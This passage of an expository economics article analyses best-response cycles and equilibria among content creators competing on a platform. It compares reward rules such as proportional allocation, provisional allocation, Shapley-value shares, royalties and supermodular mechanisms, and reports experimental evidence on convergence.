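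$$Q_1 = 0.5x_1, \qquad Q_2 = x_2,$$

with costs of $0.25x_i$. Neither creator affects the other's quality, so this game shows a weakness of winner-takes-all that exists even without spillovers.

There is no pure equilibrium, for the same reason as among the content producers in the previous section, except that here only creator 2 can always break a tie by working harder. There is no best response to an idle rival because any positive effort wins, and a smaller positive effort would win with less work.

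When effort moves in steps of 0.1, best responses exist and form a cycle of twelve moves. Creator 1 raises her effort to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, and creator 2 responds with 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, staying ahead each time. Creator 1 then gives up, creator 2 drops to 0.1, and creator 1 returns with 0.3. The cycle can be longer than four moves because each creator's best response rises with the other's effort over part of the range and falls over another part.

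This game does not even have a mixed equilibrium if tied creators split the audience equally. Creator 2 would never choose a quality above 0.5, the most creator 1 can produce, because a slightly lower quality would still win with less effort. Creator 1 can therefore at least tie by using full effort, which earns her 0.25 or more. Creator 2 can earn almost 0.875 by going just above 0.5. Since both must earn a positive payoff in equilibrium, neither can choose a quality that always loses. Both would therefore have to choose the lowest quality in use with positive probability, but then creator 2 could gain by going slightly above it.

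If ties go to creator 2 instead, a mixed equilibrium exists. Creator 1 is idle with probability 7/8 and otherwise picks a quality at random between 0 and 0.5. Creator 2 chooses exactly 0.5 with probability 3/4 and otherwise picks at random from the same range.

### The proportional rule at zero quality

The second game uses the proportional rule and does have a spillover:

$$Q_1 = 0.5x_1, \qquad Q_2 = x_1x_2,$$

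again with costs of $0.25x_i$. Both qualities are proportional to creator 1's effort, so it cancels out of the shares. For any positive $x_1$, creator 1's payoff is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2x_2} - 0.25x_1.$$

Creator 1 always wants to work less, as long as she does not stop completely. If she stops, both qualities are zero, and Ohayon and colleagues assume that the platform then splits the audience equally. Creator 2's best response is about 0.914 if creator 1 works at all and zero if she does not.

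With steps of 0.1, the best responses are

$$(0,0) \xrightarrow{1} (0.1,0) \xrightarrow{2} (0.1,0.9) \xrightarrow{1} (0,0.9) \xrightarrow{2} (0,0).$$

Creator 1's withdrawal depends on the assumption about zero quality. At (0.1, 0.9) she earns 0.332. If she stops, both creators' quality falls to zero and she receives half the audience. If creators with zero quality earned nothing, she would stay, and (0.1, 0.9) would be an equilibrium on this grid.

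With continuous effort, there is no pure equilibrium under either assumption. If zero quality earns nothing, this is only because there is no smallest positive effort. At efforts (0.001, 0.914), neither creator can gain more than 0.00025 by changing her effort, so this pair is an equilibrium for practical purposes. If the platform instead splits the audience equally, at least one creator can gain 0.029 or more at every pair of efforts.

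Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, argues that zero is the wrong lower limit. In his model, each player's performance is her effort $x_i$ plus random noise, and the best performance wins. For one particular noise distribution, player $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

This is Tullock's formula with $a_i = e^{x_i}$ in place of effort. A player who does nothing has $a_i = 1$, so the denominator is never zero and the payoffs are continuous. An equilibrium then exists, and it is pure if costs are sufficiently convex.

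Lagziel's contests have no quality spillovers, but a minimum effort also solves the problem here. If both creators must choose at least 0.1, creator 1 chooses 0.1 and creator 2 chooses 0.914, and neither wants to change. The two-creator example avoids the problem because older articles give both creators a positive quality before they do any work.

### A checking procedure

These examples suggest the following procedure.

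1. Write down what players receive when they tie and when all qualities are zero. If the result could depend on this, repeat the analysis with a different rule.
2. Put efforts on a grid and compute the payoffs. With two players, draw the best-response arrows between actions, as in the first section. With more players, draw them between profiles. An equilibrium is then a profile with no outgoing arrow.
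3. Follow the arrows from several starting points, using more than one order of moves.
4. Examine the continuous game separately. If payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave in each player's own effort, a pure equilibrium exists even if the grid has none. If the grid has an equilibrium, refine it and check whether the equilibrium moves towards a jump in the payoffs, as in the last game.
5. Compute the slopes at any equilibrium and simulate small steps as well as full best responses.

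The order of moves matters most with three or more players, as in the copying ring. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three players and two actions each. From one starting point, if the players move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, play cycles through four profiles forever. If a randomly chosen player moves each time, play eventually reaches the game's only pure equilibrium.

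They also show how common this is when every payoff is an independent random draw. With more than two players, the fraction of games where a fixed order leads to a pure equilibrium approaches zero as games get larger, but a random order reaches one in almost all large games that have one. With two players, both orders are equally likely to reach a pure equilibrium. If each player has $m$ actions, the probability is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ for large $m$, or 18% with 100 actions.

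A simulation that never settles is therefore weak evidence that no equilibrium exists. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) cites Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's stronger negative result that no simple adaptive process is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

### How common cycles are in random games

Pangallo and colleagues counted cycles and equilibria in random two-player games. With 30 actions per player and independent payoffs, 84% of games have at least one best-response cycle, but only 36% have no pure equilibrium. The other 48% of games have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium. They make up more than half of the games with a cycle, so finding a cycle does not show that a game lacks a pure equilibrium.

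Pure equilibria are less likely when two players compete for a fixed audience, because the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Karelas and colleagues report that a random zero-sum game with $n$ actions per player has on average $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$ pure equilibria. Such a game almost never has more than one, so this average is also the probability that it has any. That probability is 2/3 with two actions per player and about 1 in 9,200 with ten. In large random zero-sum games, the number of four-move best-response cycles approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/2, so about 39% of these games have at least one such cycle.

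However, payoffs from smooth production functions are far from random. In the two-creator example, continuity and quasi-concavity guarantee an equilibrium when effort is continuous, although none of the grids above contains one.

Pangallo and his co-authors also tested whether cycles predict behaviour under other learning rules. They simulated six, including fictitious play and a rule that fits data from human experiments well. The share of best responses that belonged to cycles predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted $R^2$ above 0.75 in every case. But play that failed to converge was often chaotic and did not usually follow the cycle, so best-response cycles are more useful for predicting instability than for predicting what players will do next.

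### All-pay contests with spillovers

When a contest with a winner's prize has no pure equilibrium, one can often compute a mixed one. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2009), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, study two identical players. The one who exerts more effort wins, and each player's effort also affects the other's payoff by an amount that may depend on who wins. They prove that a symmetric pure equilibrium can exist only if trying harder does not leave a losing player worse off. If effort lowers a loser's payoff and brings no offsetting benefit, the symmetric equilibrium must be mixed.

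Suppose the prize is worth 1 and effort costs 1 per unit. Without spillovers, each player picks an effort at random between 0 and 1. Now let the winner also receive half of the loser's effort, as when she can use the loser's research. The probability that a player's effort is at most $w$ becomes

$$F(w) = 2\ln(1 + 0.5w),$$

and average effort rises from 0.5 to 0.59. If the loser receives half of the winner's effort instead, average effort falls to 0.43, because losing is now less bad. The players earn nothing on average in the first case and 0.21 each in the second.

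In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2024) allow the players to differ and the value of the prize to depend on both players' efforts. They prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, which is mixed. In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 choose efforts $s_1$ and $s_2$ at costs $3s_1$ and $4s_2$, and the prize is worth $2 + s_1 + 2s_2$ to player 1 and $1 + s_2 + 2s_1$ to player 2.

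The first step of the construction is to find, for each player, the probability density of effort that would keep the other indifferent. The second is to find the effort level at which each density has accumulated a probability of 1, which is 0.46 for player 1 and 1.58 for player 2. The third is to cut both densities off at the lower of these two limits, 0.46, and assign any leftover probability to zero effort. Player 2 therefore exerts zero effort with probability 0.52. Player 1's expected payoff is 1.04, and player 2's is zero.

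Betto and Thomas also find that a player with higher costs can earn more than her rival, even if both value the prize in the same way. Lowering an underdog's costs may therefore make her worse off.

In both models, the player with more effort wins, and spillovers change only the payoffs from winning and losing. Quality spillovers can also change who wins, because a writer's effort may make her rival's article better than her own, so these formulas do not apply directly to winner-takes-all competition among writers with quality spillovers.

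## Changing the reward rule so that complementarity returns

A platform that always gives away its whole audience cannot make effort a strategic complement for both of two writers. It can if it rewards each writer for her own quality alone and keeps whatever audience is left over. Ohayon and colleagues propose a family of such rules, which they call provisional allocation. The platform reserves a share $p_i$ of the audience for each creator, with the reserved shares adding up to at most 1. Each creator then receives a fraction of her reserved share equal to her quality:

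$$M_i(Q) = p_i Q_i.$$

Quality runs from 0 to 1, so a creator with a reserved share of 0.5 and a quality of 0.6 gets 30% of the audience. The platform shows the other 20% something else, such as AI-generated filler, instead of sending them to her rivals.

Under provisional allocation, the term containing the rival's complementarity disappears from the chain-rule formula for the cross-partial of a payoff, because a rival's quality no longer affects the creator's share. The curvature term also disappears, because the share is linear in her own quality. The remaining term is $p_i$ times the cross-partial of the creator's own quality. Effort complementarity ensures that this term is never negative, and it therefore guarantees strategic complementarity.

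### What the rule guarantees

Ohayon and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that every game with positive spillovers and effort complementarity has a pure equilibrium under any provisional allocation rule. It also has a largest equilibrium, which has the highest total quality of any equilibrium and gives every creator at least as high a payoff as the others. Creators reach this equilibrium if they all start at full effort and repeatedly best-respond.

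The rule makes the game supermodular, so it has a largest equilibrium, which best responses reach when they start from full effort. Of all the equilibria, this one has the highest total quality, because no creator's effort lowers anyone's quality. It also has the highest payoffs, by the earlier ranking argument, because a rival's effort can no longer reduce a creator's readership.

The proposition does not guarantee that anyone works hard. If the reserved shares are too small to cover the cost of effort, everyone may be idle even in the largest equilibrium.

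### The two-creator example, repaired

Suppose each creator in the two-creator example has a reserved share of one half. Full effort adds 0.05 to creator 1's quality and so 0.025 to her share, which exceeds her cost of 0.02 whatever creator 2 does. For creator 2, full effort costs 0.07 and adds 0.05 to her share if creator 1 is idle and 0.1 if creator 1 works. Creator 1 therefore always works, so creator 2 does too, and full effort by both is the only equilibrium.

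The qualities are then 0.45 and 0.6. The creators receive 22.5% and 30% of the audience, and the platform withholds the remaining 47.5%.

| Rule | Total quality | Audience withheld | Payoff of creator 1 | Payoff of creator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, at the equilibrium | 0.83 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.495 |
| Proportional, average over the cycle | 0.90 | 0 | 0.466 | 0.489 |
| Provisional, $p = (1/2, 1/2)$ | 1.05 | 47.5% | 0.205 | 0.230 |
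| Provisional, with rescaled quality | 1.05 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.430 |

The rule as defined above (third row) raises total quality by a quarter compared with the proportional equilibrium, but both creators lose more than half their payoff. A different split barely helps, because creator 1 needs a reserved share of at least 0.4 to work, and with $p = (0.4, 0.6)$ the platform still withholds 46% of the audience.

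Most of this loss comes from the scale on which the platform measures quality. No creator in the example can reach a quality of 1, so none can earn her whole reserved share. If the platform divides each creator's quality by the highest she can reach (0.45 for creator 1 and 0.6 for creator 2) and then applies the same rule, each creator works whatever the other does. Each receives half the audience, so none of it is left over. The last row of the table shows this case. The creators earn less than under the proportional rule mainly because they work more.

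Rescaling requires the platform to know how good each creator's work could become. If it guesses too low, it may promise more audience than it has, and if it guesses too high, it again withholds some of its audience. Ohayon and colleagues already assume that the platform knows how efforts translate into qualities.

### Who pays for the withheld audience

Readers may also lose. Ohayon and colleagues measure welfare by total quality, whether or not anyone sees the articles, but they mention the alternative of weighting each creator's quality by her share. By that alternative measure, the average reader gets a quality of 0.42 in the proportional equilibrium. Under the unscaled provisional rule, the average reader gets 0.28 from the two creators plus 0.475 times the filler's quality. Readers are therefore better off only if the filler's quality is above about 0.28. For readers to be better off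 than in the cycle, where the average reader gets 0.45, the filler's quality must exceed about 0.36.

A platform might accept the rule if filler earns it money, for instance as advertising, but it would then have a reason to reserve less for creators than their work requires. Creators in the model also cannot leave the platform, whereas a real writer who loses half her income might.

The platform must also stick to its reward rule. Once the articles exist, it can please readers by breaking the rule and showing them good articles instead of filler. If creators expect it to distribute the leftover audience this way, they are again competing for a fixed total.

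### Five axioms that single out the rule

Ohayon and colleagues also argue that a platform with certain aims has no other choice. They impose five axioms on a reward rule:

1. Best responses do not cycle in any game.
2. A creator's share strictly rises with her own quality.
3. Her share never rises with a rival's quality.
4. Her share is concave in her own quality, so a mixture of two qualities never earns more than their average would.
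5. A creator with zero quality gets nothing.

Their Theorem 6 states that any twice continuously differentiable rule satisfying all five is a provisional allocation rule.

The proof first shows that a creator's share cannot depend on a rival's quality. If an increase in a rival's quality lowered the share anywhere, the game described in the section on cycles would produce a four-move cycle. The third axiom rules out an increase in the share. Each creator's share is therefore a function $F_i(Q_i)$ of their own quality alone.

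The next step is to show that $F_i$ cannot have diminishing returns. Suppose a platform gives each creator a share of $\sqrt{Q_i}/2$, and

$$Q_1 = 0.1 + 0.05x_1 + 0.3x_2, \qquad Q_2 = 0.4 + 0.1x_2(1 + x_1),$$

with costs of $0.025x_1$ and $0.05x_2$. When creator 2 is idle, full effort raises creator 1's share by 0.036, so she works. When creator 2 works, creator 1's quality is already high, the same effort adds only 0.019, and she stops. Creator 2 wants to work only if creator 1 does, so the four-move cycle returns even though the creators no longer compete for readers. The proof constructs such a game wherever $F_i$ is strictly concave.

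So $F_i$ must be convex. The fourth axiom also requires it to be concave, so it is a straight line, and by the fifth axiom it passes through zero. The slopes $p_i$ add up to at most 1 because the shares cannot total more than the whole audience, even if every quality is 1.

Without the fourth axiom, a share of $p_iQ_i^2$ would also qualify, and it too makes efforts strategic complements. Ohayon and colleagues justify the axiom as protection against creators who split their work among several accounts. But a squared rule gives creators no reason to split, since one article of quality 0.6 earns twice as much as two of quality 0.3. A better argument against squaring is that the platform withholds more of the audience. In the two-creator example with $p = (1/2, 1/2)$, both creators would still work, but the platform would withhold 72%.

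### A cycle that survives the repair

The first axiom is too strong for the rule it is supposed to single out. Let three creators stand in a ring, where each builds on the work of the one before her:

$$Q_i = x_i(0.2 + 0.8x_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \tfrac13, \qquad c_i = 0.2x_i.$$

Creator $i$'s payoff is

$$U_i = \frac{x_i(0.8x_{i-1} - 0.4)}{3}.$$

Each creator's best response is full effort if her predecessor's effort is above 0.5 and no effort if it is below. The creators therefore copy their predecessors, and if they move one at a time, they can follow the six-profile loop of the copying ring forever. Each move in the loop raises the mover's payoff by 0.133.

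Changing the reserved shares does not remove the loop, because for any positive $p_i$, a cost of $0.6p_ix_i$ produces the same one. So with three or more creators, every provisional allocation rule that satisfies the second axiom violates the first. Since Theorem 6 rules out every other smooth rule, no smooth rule satisfies all five axioms.

The characterisation can be repaired by weakening the first axiom to require only that no two creators cycle while everyone else's effort stays fixed. The proof of Theorem 6 uses only cycles of this kind. Provisional allocation never produces them, because two players whose efforts are complements cannot cycle if they take turns.

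Proposition 2 still holds. In the ring, full effort by all three creators is the largest equilibrium and gives each a payoff of 0.133, while an equilibrium with no effort gives each a payoff of zero. However, the platform cannot assume that creators will reach the better equilibrium from every starting point. Suppose only one creator is working at first, and at each step one creator, chosen at random from those who want to change their effort, does so. Play then ends at full effort with probability 1/3 and at no effort with probability 2/3.

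The platform could improve these odds with a temporary subsidy. Creator 1 loses 0.133 by working when her predecessor is idle, so a slightly larger payment keeps her working until creators 2 and 3 have started working too, after which she works without the subsidy.

The problem arises only when influence runs in a circle. In the two-creator example, help flows only from creator 1 to creator 2, so creator 1 settles first and creator 2 responds once.

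### Choosing the reserved shares

Even with equilibrium guaranteed, the platform has to decide how much to reserve for whom. Ohayon and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the $p$ that gives the highest total quality in the largest equilibrium, so an efficient algorithm that always finds it exists only if P = NP.

They show this by encoding a famous hard problem, which is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Let $N$ creators have

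$$Q_i = \frac{x_i}{N}\big(1 + \text{number of working neighbours}\big), \qquad c_i = \frac{x_i}{N},$$

where neighbours are creators who help each other. A creator with $n$ working neighbours works only if $p_i$ is at least $1/(n+1)$.

Suppose the working creator with the most working neighbours has $n$ of them. She needs a reserved share of at least $1/(n+1)$, and so does each of these neighbours, because none of them has more help than she does. Together these $n+1$ creators use up the whole audience, leaving nothing for anyone else. They can all work only if each has $n$ working neighbours, which means that they all help one another. A platform that maximises total quality must therefore find the largest such group.

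The best total quality is also hard to approximate. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ of it unless NP = ZPP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that never errs. Without spillovers, the problem becomes a knapsack problem, in which the audience is the knapsack and each creator is an item that takes up some of it, so it is still NP-hard.

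Ohayon and colleagues therefore look for special cases. Their first algorithm ignores spillovers altogether. It works out how each creator would respond to each possible reserved share if everyone else were idle, then solves the resulting knapsack problem. Reserved shares must be multiples of some $\varepsilon$, and the running time is proportional to $N/\varepsilon^2$. If each creator's quality is concave in her own effort, and rivals' work can multiply her quality by at most $1 + \beta$ and the marginal product of her effort by at most $1 + \eta$, total quality is at least

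$$\frac{OPT}{(1+\beta)\big(1 + \min\{\eta + N\varepsilon, \lceil\eta\rceil\}\big)} - 1,$$

where $OPT$ is the best total quality on the same grid of shares. With 100 creators, an optimum of 50, $\beta = \eta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee is about 31.

The subtracted 1 makes the formula useless for small groups. In the two-creator example, where $\beta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 1$, its guarantee is negative. The algorithm also misses a better outcome in this example. On her own, creator 2 needs a reserved share of 0.7 to work, and creator 1 needs 0.4, so the algorithm reserves a share for only one of them. It selects creator 2, for a total quality of 0.9. But once creator 1 works, creator 2 needs only 0.35, so the platform could have had both creators working and a total quality of 1.05.

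A related algorithm accounts for spillovers and finds the best reserved shares on the grid, but only for linear costs and tree-shaped networks, where each creator learns from at most one other. It starts with creators who help nobody and moves up the tree. Once it fixes whether a creator works, the branches below her interact only through the audience they share, so it can solve each branch separately and then divide the audience between them.

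The second main algorithm is for large random networks. It sorts creators by cost and selects as many of the lowest-cost ones as the total reward allows, reserving for each just enough to make her work. Ohayon and colleagues assume linear costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, links that form independently with probability $r$, and independent strengths with mean $\bar q$. For large $N$, the algorithm achieves at least $1 - CN^{-1/4}$ of the best total quality with probability at least $1 - 5e^{-\sqrt{N}/4}$, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. Its running time grows with $N^2$.

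We can roughly estimate how many creators will work. Up to a common scale, the $k$ cheapest creators have total costs of about $k^2/(2N)$, and each has a quality of about $\bar q r k$ when all $k$ work. Their reserved shares add up to about $k/(2\bar q r N)$, which is at most 1 when $k$ is at most $2\bar q r N$. If $\bar q$ and $r$ are both 0.5, about half the creators work.

In simulations, the algorithm already performed well with 100 creators. It can ignore who helps whom because, in a large random network, every working creator receives roughly the same amount of help. Writers are unlikely to receive roughly equal help if a few reporters supply most of the material that others reuse.

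### The Shapley-value rule

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) also withholds some of the audience, but it gets stability from a potential function instead of complementarity. In its model, each player chooses one item from a finite list, and a user's satisfaction with an item is a number between 0 and 1. Players want the platform to display their items to as many users as possible. They have no costs, and one player's choice does not change how good another's item is.

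The platform gives each player her Shapley value, which is her average contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. If two items have qualities of 0.45 and 0.6, the better one contributes 0.6 when it arrives first and 0.15 when it arrives second, so its share is 0.375. The other contributes 0.45 when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second, so its share is 0.225. The shares add up to 0.6, the quality of the better item, and the platform shows neither item to the remaining 40% of users.

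This game has a potential, which can be built by cutting the quality scale into thin slices. The players whose quality reaches a slice divide it equally, and each slice that $k$ players reach adds $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$ to the potential. A player who raises her quality and becomes the $k$-th to reach a slice earns $1/k$ of it, and the potential rises by the same amount. Any sequence of profitable moves must therefore end in a pure equilibrium.

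Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that a platform must sometimes show no item if its rule is to be fair and guarantee a pure equilibrium. Fairness here means that an item with zero satisfaction never appears, equally good items are equally likely to appear, the best item is more likely to appear than any worse one, and other users' tastes do not affect what a user sees. The counterexample for rules that always show an item has three items and three users whose tastes rotate, as in rock, paper, scissors. If the chance of showing anything must equal the quality of the best item, the Shapley rule is the only fair rule that guarantees a pure equilibrium.

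In one example, total user satisfaction is 2.145 under the Shapley rule, compared with 2 when the platform always shows the best item, because the Shapley rule leads one player to offer a different item. The Shapley rule does not guarantee such a gain. If users get nothing from seeing no item, their losses relative to the best possible outcome can be arbitrarily large under either rule. If they would rather see no item, as when the items are advertisements in an app, the best possible outcome is at most four times as good for them as an equilibrium under the Shapley rule.

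In the two-creator example, the Shapley rule also leads both creators to work. The platform withholds 40%, and creators 1 and 2 earn 0.205 and 0.305. Creator 1 does as well as under unscaled provisional allocation with equal reserved shares, and creator 2 does better.

This success does not extend to all games with spillovers, because a creator's effort can then change her rival's quality and the potential argument fails. Suppose

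$$Q_1 = 0.6 + 0.04x_1, \qquad Q_2 = 0.3 + 0.1x_2(1 + x_1),$$

with costs of $0.02x_1$ and $0.07x_2$. Creator 1 always has the better article, so her share is $Q_1 - Q_2/2$, and creator 2's is $Q_2/2$. Full effort adds 0.04 to creator 1's share if creator 2 is idle, but costs her 0.01 of the audience if creator 2 works. Creator 2 gains 0.05 from working if creator 1 is idle and 0.1 if creator 1 works. Their best responses run through the same four-move cycle as under the proportional rule. If they can choose only zero or full effort, there is no pure equilibrium.

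### Adding complementarity with money

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. Some researchers in the field design rules that make the resulting game supermodular, usually by adding payments.

Chen (2002), in *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, does this for public goods, such as clean air. A Lindahl allocation gives each person a personal price at which everyone wants the same amount of the good, and it is efficient. In her mechanism, each of $n \geq 3$ people announces a change $m_i$ to the amount of the good and an estimate $z_i$ of the final amount $Y = \sum_k m_k$. Person $i$ then pays

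$$T_i = P_iY + \frac12(z_i - Y)^2 + \frac{\delta}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}(z_j - Y)^2, \qquad P_i = \frac{b}{n} - \gamma\sum_{j\neq i}m_j + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{j \neq i}z_j,$$

where $b$ is the cost of a unit of the good. The squared terms penalise wrong estimates and vanish in equilibrium.

The designer chooses $\gamma$ and $\delta$. If person $i$ values the good at $v_i(Y)$ plus money, two cross-partials could be negative:

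$$\frac{\partial^2 U_i}{\partial m_i\,\partial m_j} = v_i'' + \gamma - 1 - (n-1)\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 U_i}{\partial m_i\,\partial z_j} = \delta - \frac{\gamma}{n}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ raises the first and lowers the second, so $\gamma$ has to lie in a range. With three people, $v_i'' = -1$ and $\delta = 3$, that range is from 8 to 9. The mechanism then has a unique equilibrium, and a wide class of learning processes converges to it. Until they converge, the payments may not equal the cost of the good. Van Essen's *A Simple Supermodular Mechanism that Implements Lindahl Allocations* later introduced a mechanism with similar properties that does not become more complex as more people join.

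*Supermodular mechanism design* (Mathevet, 2010) studies people with private information. In its main example, two agents report how much they value a public good, and each true value $\theta_i$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A standard payment scheme makes honest reporting an equilibrium. But if agent 2 overstates her value by $b$ on average, agent 1 wants to understate hers by about $2b$, whereas if agent 1 overstates by $b$, agent 2 wants to overstate by $b$ too. Because one best response is decreasing and the other is increasing, the reports can cycle forever.

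Mathevet adds the term

$$\rho_i\,\hat\theta_i\left(\hat\theta_j - \tfrac12\right)$$

to agent $i$'s payment, where $\hat\theta_i$ and $\hat\theta_j$ are the two reports. If agent $j$ is honest, the bracket averages to zero, so honesty remains an equilibrium. But the term adds $\rho_i$ to agent $i$'s cross-partial. Her response to an overstatement of $b$ changes from about $-2b$ to $(\rho_1 - 2)b$ for agent 1, and from $b$ to $(\rho_2 + 1)b$ for agent 2.

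With $\rho_1 = 2.5$ and $\rho_2 = -0.5$, each agent responds by overstating half as much as the other, and honesty is the only equilibrium. With the larger values $\rho_1 = 4$ and $\rho_2 = 1$, each agent doubles the other's exaggeration, and there are two more equilibria, one in which both always report the lowest possible value and one in which both always report the highest. A designer should therefore add only as much complementarity as necessary.

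The two-agent version cannot balance its budget, for the same reason that two writers dividing a fixed audience cannot both face strategic complements. If the payments always sum to zero, so do their cross-partials, but agent 1's payment needs a cross-partial of at least 2 and agent 2's needs at least −1, for a total of at least 1. With three or more agents, the money that makes agents 1 and 2 complements can come from agent 3. The amount she pays does not depend on her own report, so it does not affect her incentives.

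Mathevet proves that this works for any efficient decision as long as the original substitutability is bounded. Without the budget requirement, he can convert almost any mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. The conversion leaves each agent's expected payoff unchanged but makes her payment riskier, because it now depends on what others report. In *Finite Supermodular Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Taneva and Mathevet extend the method to cases where one agent's information affects how much another values the outcome.

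### Royalties and shared revenue

The platform can also repair the two-creator example with a payment, without withholding any audience. Suppose it keeps the proportional rule but pays creator 1 a royalty of 0.4 for each unit by which creator 2's quality exceeds 0.4. Creator 1 now benefits from the help she gives, and full effort is her best choice whatever creator 2 does. Creator 2 then works too. The royalty comes to 0.08, and the creators earn 0.489 and 0.501, about as much as in the equilibrium without the royalty.

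The rule requires the platform to know who helps whom and to find money worth 8% of its audience. It is also tailored to this game. Creator 1's reward still falls with creator 2's quality at some quality levels, so Ohayon et al.'s construction would produce a cycle in another game.

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies revenue sharing on a platform whose AI competes with creators for readers under the proportional rule. Creators choose both the quality of their content and how much of it the AI may use. The AI's quality is $\alpha$ times the total quality of the shared content. The platform returns a fraction $\rho$ of the AI's revenue to creators in proportion to what they shared.

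For given qualities, a creator does best to share everything if

$$\rho > \frac{x_i}{x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}x_j + \alpha\sum_{j \neq i}x_js_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the quality of creator $j$'s content and $s_j$ is the fraction of it that she shares. If the inequality is reversed, she does best to share nothing. Sharing takes readers away from all creators but pays only those who share, so it appeals most to creators with a small part of the market.

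The threshold falls as others share more, which can set off a cascade. With four equally good creators and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25 if nobody else shares and 0.18 if everyone else does. At $\rho = 0.2$, all sharing and none sharing are therefore both stable. At $\rho = 0.3$, each creator shares regardless of what the others do, but all four earn 23% less revenue than if none had shared. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma.

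Their proof that the choice of qualities has a unique equilibrium when everyone must share uses diagonal strict concavity, a condition J. B. Rosen introduced in 1965, rather than complementarity. A common test for this condition adds the two players' cross-partials. Equal and opposite cross-partials cancel, leaving only how quickly each player's marginal payoff falls with her own effort, so the condition is well suited to players who divide a fixed total. It does not hold everywhere in the two-creator example under the proportional rule, because creator 1's payoff stops being concave when creator 2 works hard.

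As the number of creators grows, a smaller $\rho$ is enough to make them share voluntarily. For costs of the form $a_ix_i^\theta$, with $\theta$ greater than 1 and at most 2, any positive $\rho$ works once there are enough creators. But when all creators have the same costs, a smaller $\rho$ also leads them to produce less. In simulations, platforms with more powerful AI did best by returning a larger fraction of the AI's revenue, even though a smaller fraction would have secured sharing. The creators in this model do not improve each other's work, so its stability result does not cover quality spillovers.

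Paying creators may also be of limited use in keeping them working without AI. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), a platform offers creators a fixed compensation, and each creator decides whether to use AI. In every equilibrium, some creators strictly prefer to use AI and none strictly prefers to work without it, so the compensation can at most make the others indifferent between the two.

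## What experiments and market data show about convergence and cycling

In theory, players in a supermodular game with one equilibrium will converge to it under almost any sensible learning rule. Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria*, tested this on people using a game in which one parameter determines whether actions are strategic complements and can be varied without changing the equilibrium.

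### Convergence around the threshold

Player 1 produces something that harms player 2, as when a factory pollutes a neighbour's water. Left alone, she would produce 960 units, three times the efficient amount. To correct this, both players first announce a price between 0 and 40. Player 1's announcement $p_1$ is the compensation that player 2 receives per unit, and player 2's announcement $p_2$ is the tax that player 1 pays per unit. Player 1 then chooses her output $x$. The payoffs are

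$$U_1 = 24x - \frac{x^2}{80} - p_2x - \alpha(p_1 - p_2)^2, \qquad U_2 = p_1x - \frac{x^2}{40} - \beta(p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

The last terms are penalties for announcing different prices. In the only equilibrium, both announce 16 and player 1 produces the efficient 320 units.

Player 1's best output is $40(24 - p_2)$. After substituting this into the payoffs, the cross-partials with respect to the two prices are $2\alpha$ for player 1 and $2\beta - 40$ for player 2, so the game is supermodular once $\beta$ reaches 20. Player 1 always does best to match player 2's price. Player 2's best response is

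$$p_2 = \frac{960 + (\beta - 20)p_1}{\beta + 40}.$$

When $\beta$ is below 20, one best response rises and the other falls, as in the two-creator example. The players would still converge if they took turns best-responding. Even at $\beta = 0$, where the slopes are 1 and −0.5, each full round halves the distance to the equilibrium. But below the threshold, the convergence guarantee that covers many other ways of learning no longer applies.

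Chen and Gazzale ran 27 sessions with 12 students each. Every session lasted 60 rounds, and players got a new random partner each round. The results below are for the last 20 rounds, with $\alpha = 20$.

| | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 18$ | $\beta = 20$ | $\beta = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of player 2's best response | −0.50 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 1 announces 16 | 5.3% | 13.3% | 24.5% | 21.7% |
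| Player 2 announces 16 | 6.2% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Player 1 announces 15, 16 or 17 | 29.8% | 45.6% | 47.8% | 44.2% |
| Player 2 announces 15, 16 or 17 | 30.2% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 65.0% |
| Share of the efficient surplus | 82.5% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 95.7% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0 to either 18 or 20 significantly increased the share of equilibrium prices, but raising it from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, did not. The threshold had only a slight effect, in that player 2s approached the equilibrium price more slowly in early rounds with $\beta = 18$ but then caught up. Chen and Gazzale also fitted a learning model to the data and ran it for 500 rounds. By then, 57% of simulated player 2s were within 1 of the equilibrium price at $\beta = 0$, compared with at least 83% at the other three values of $\beta$.

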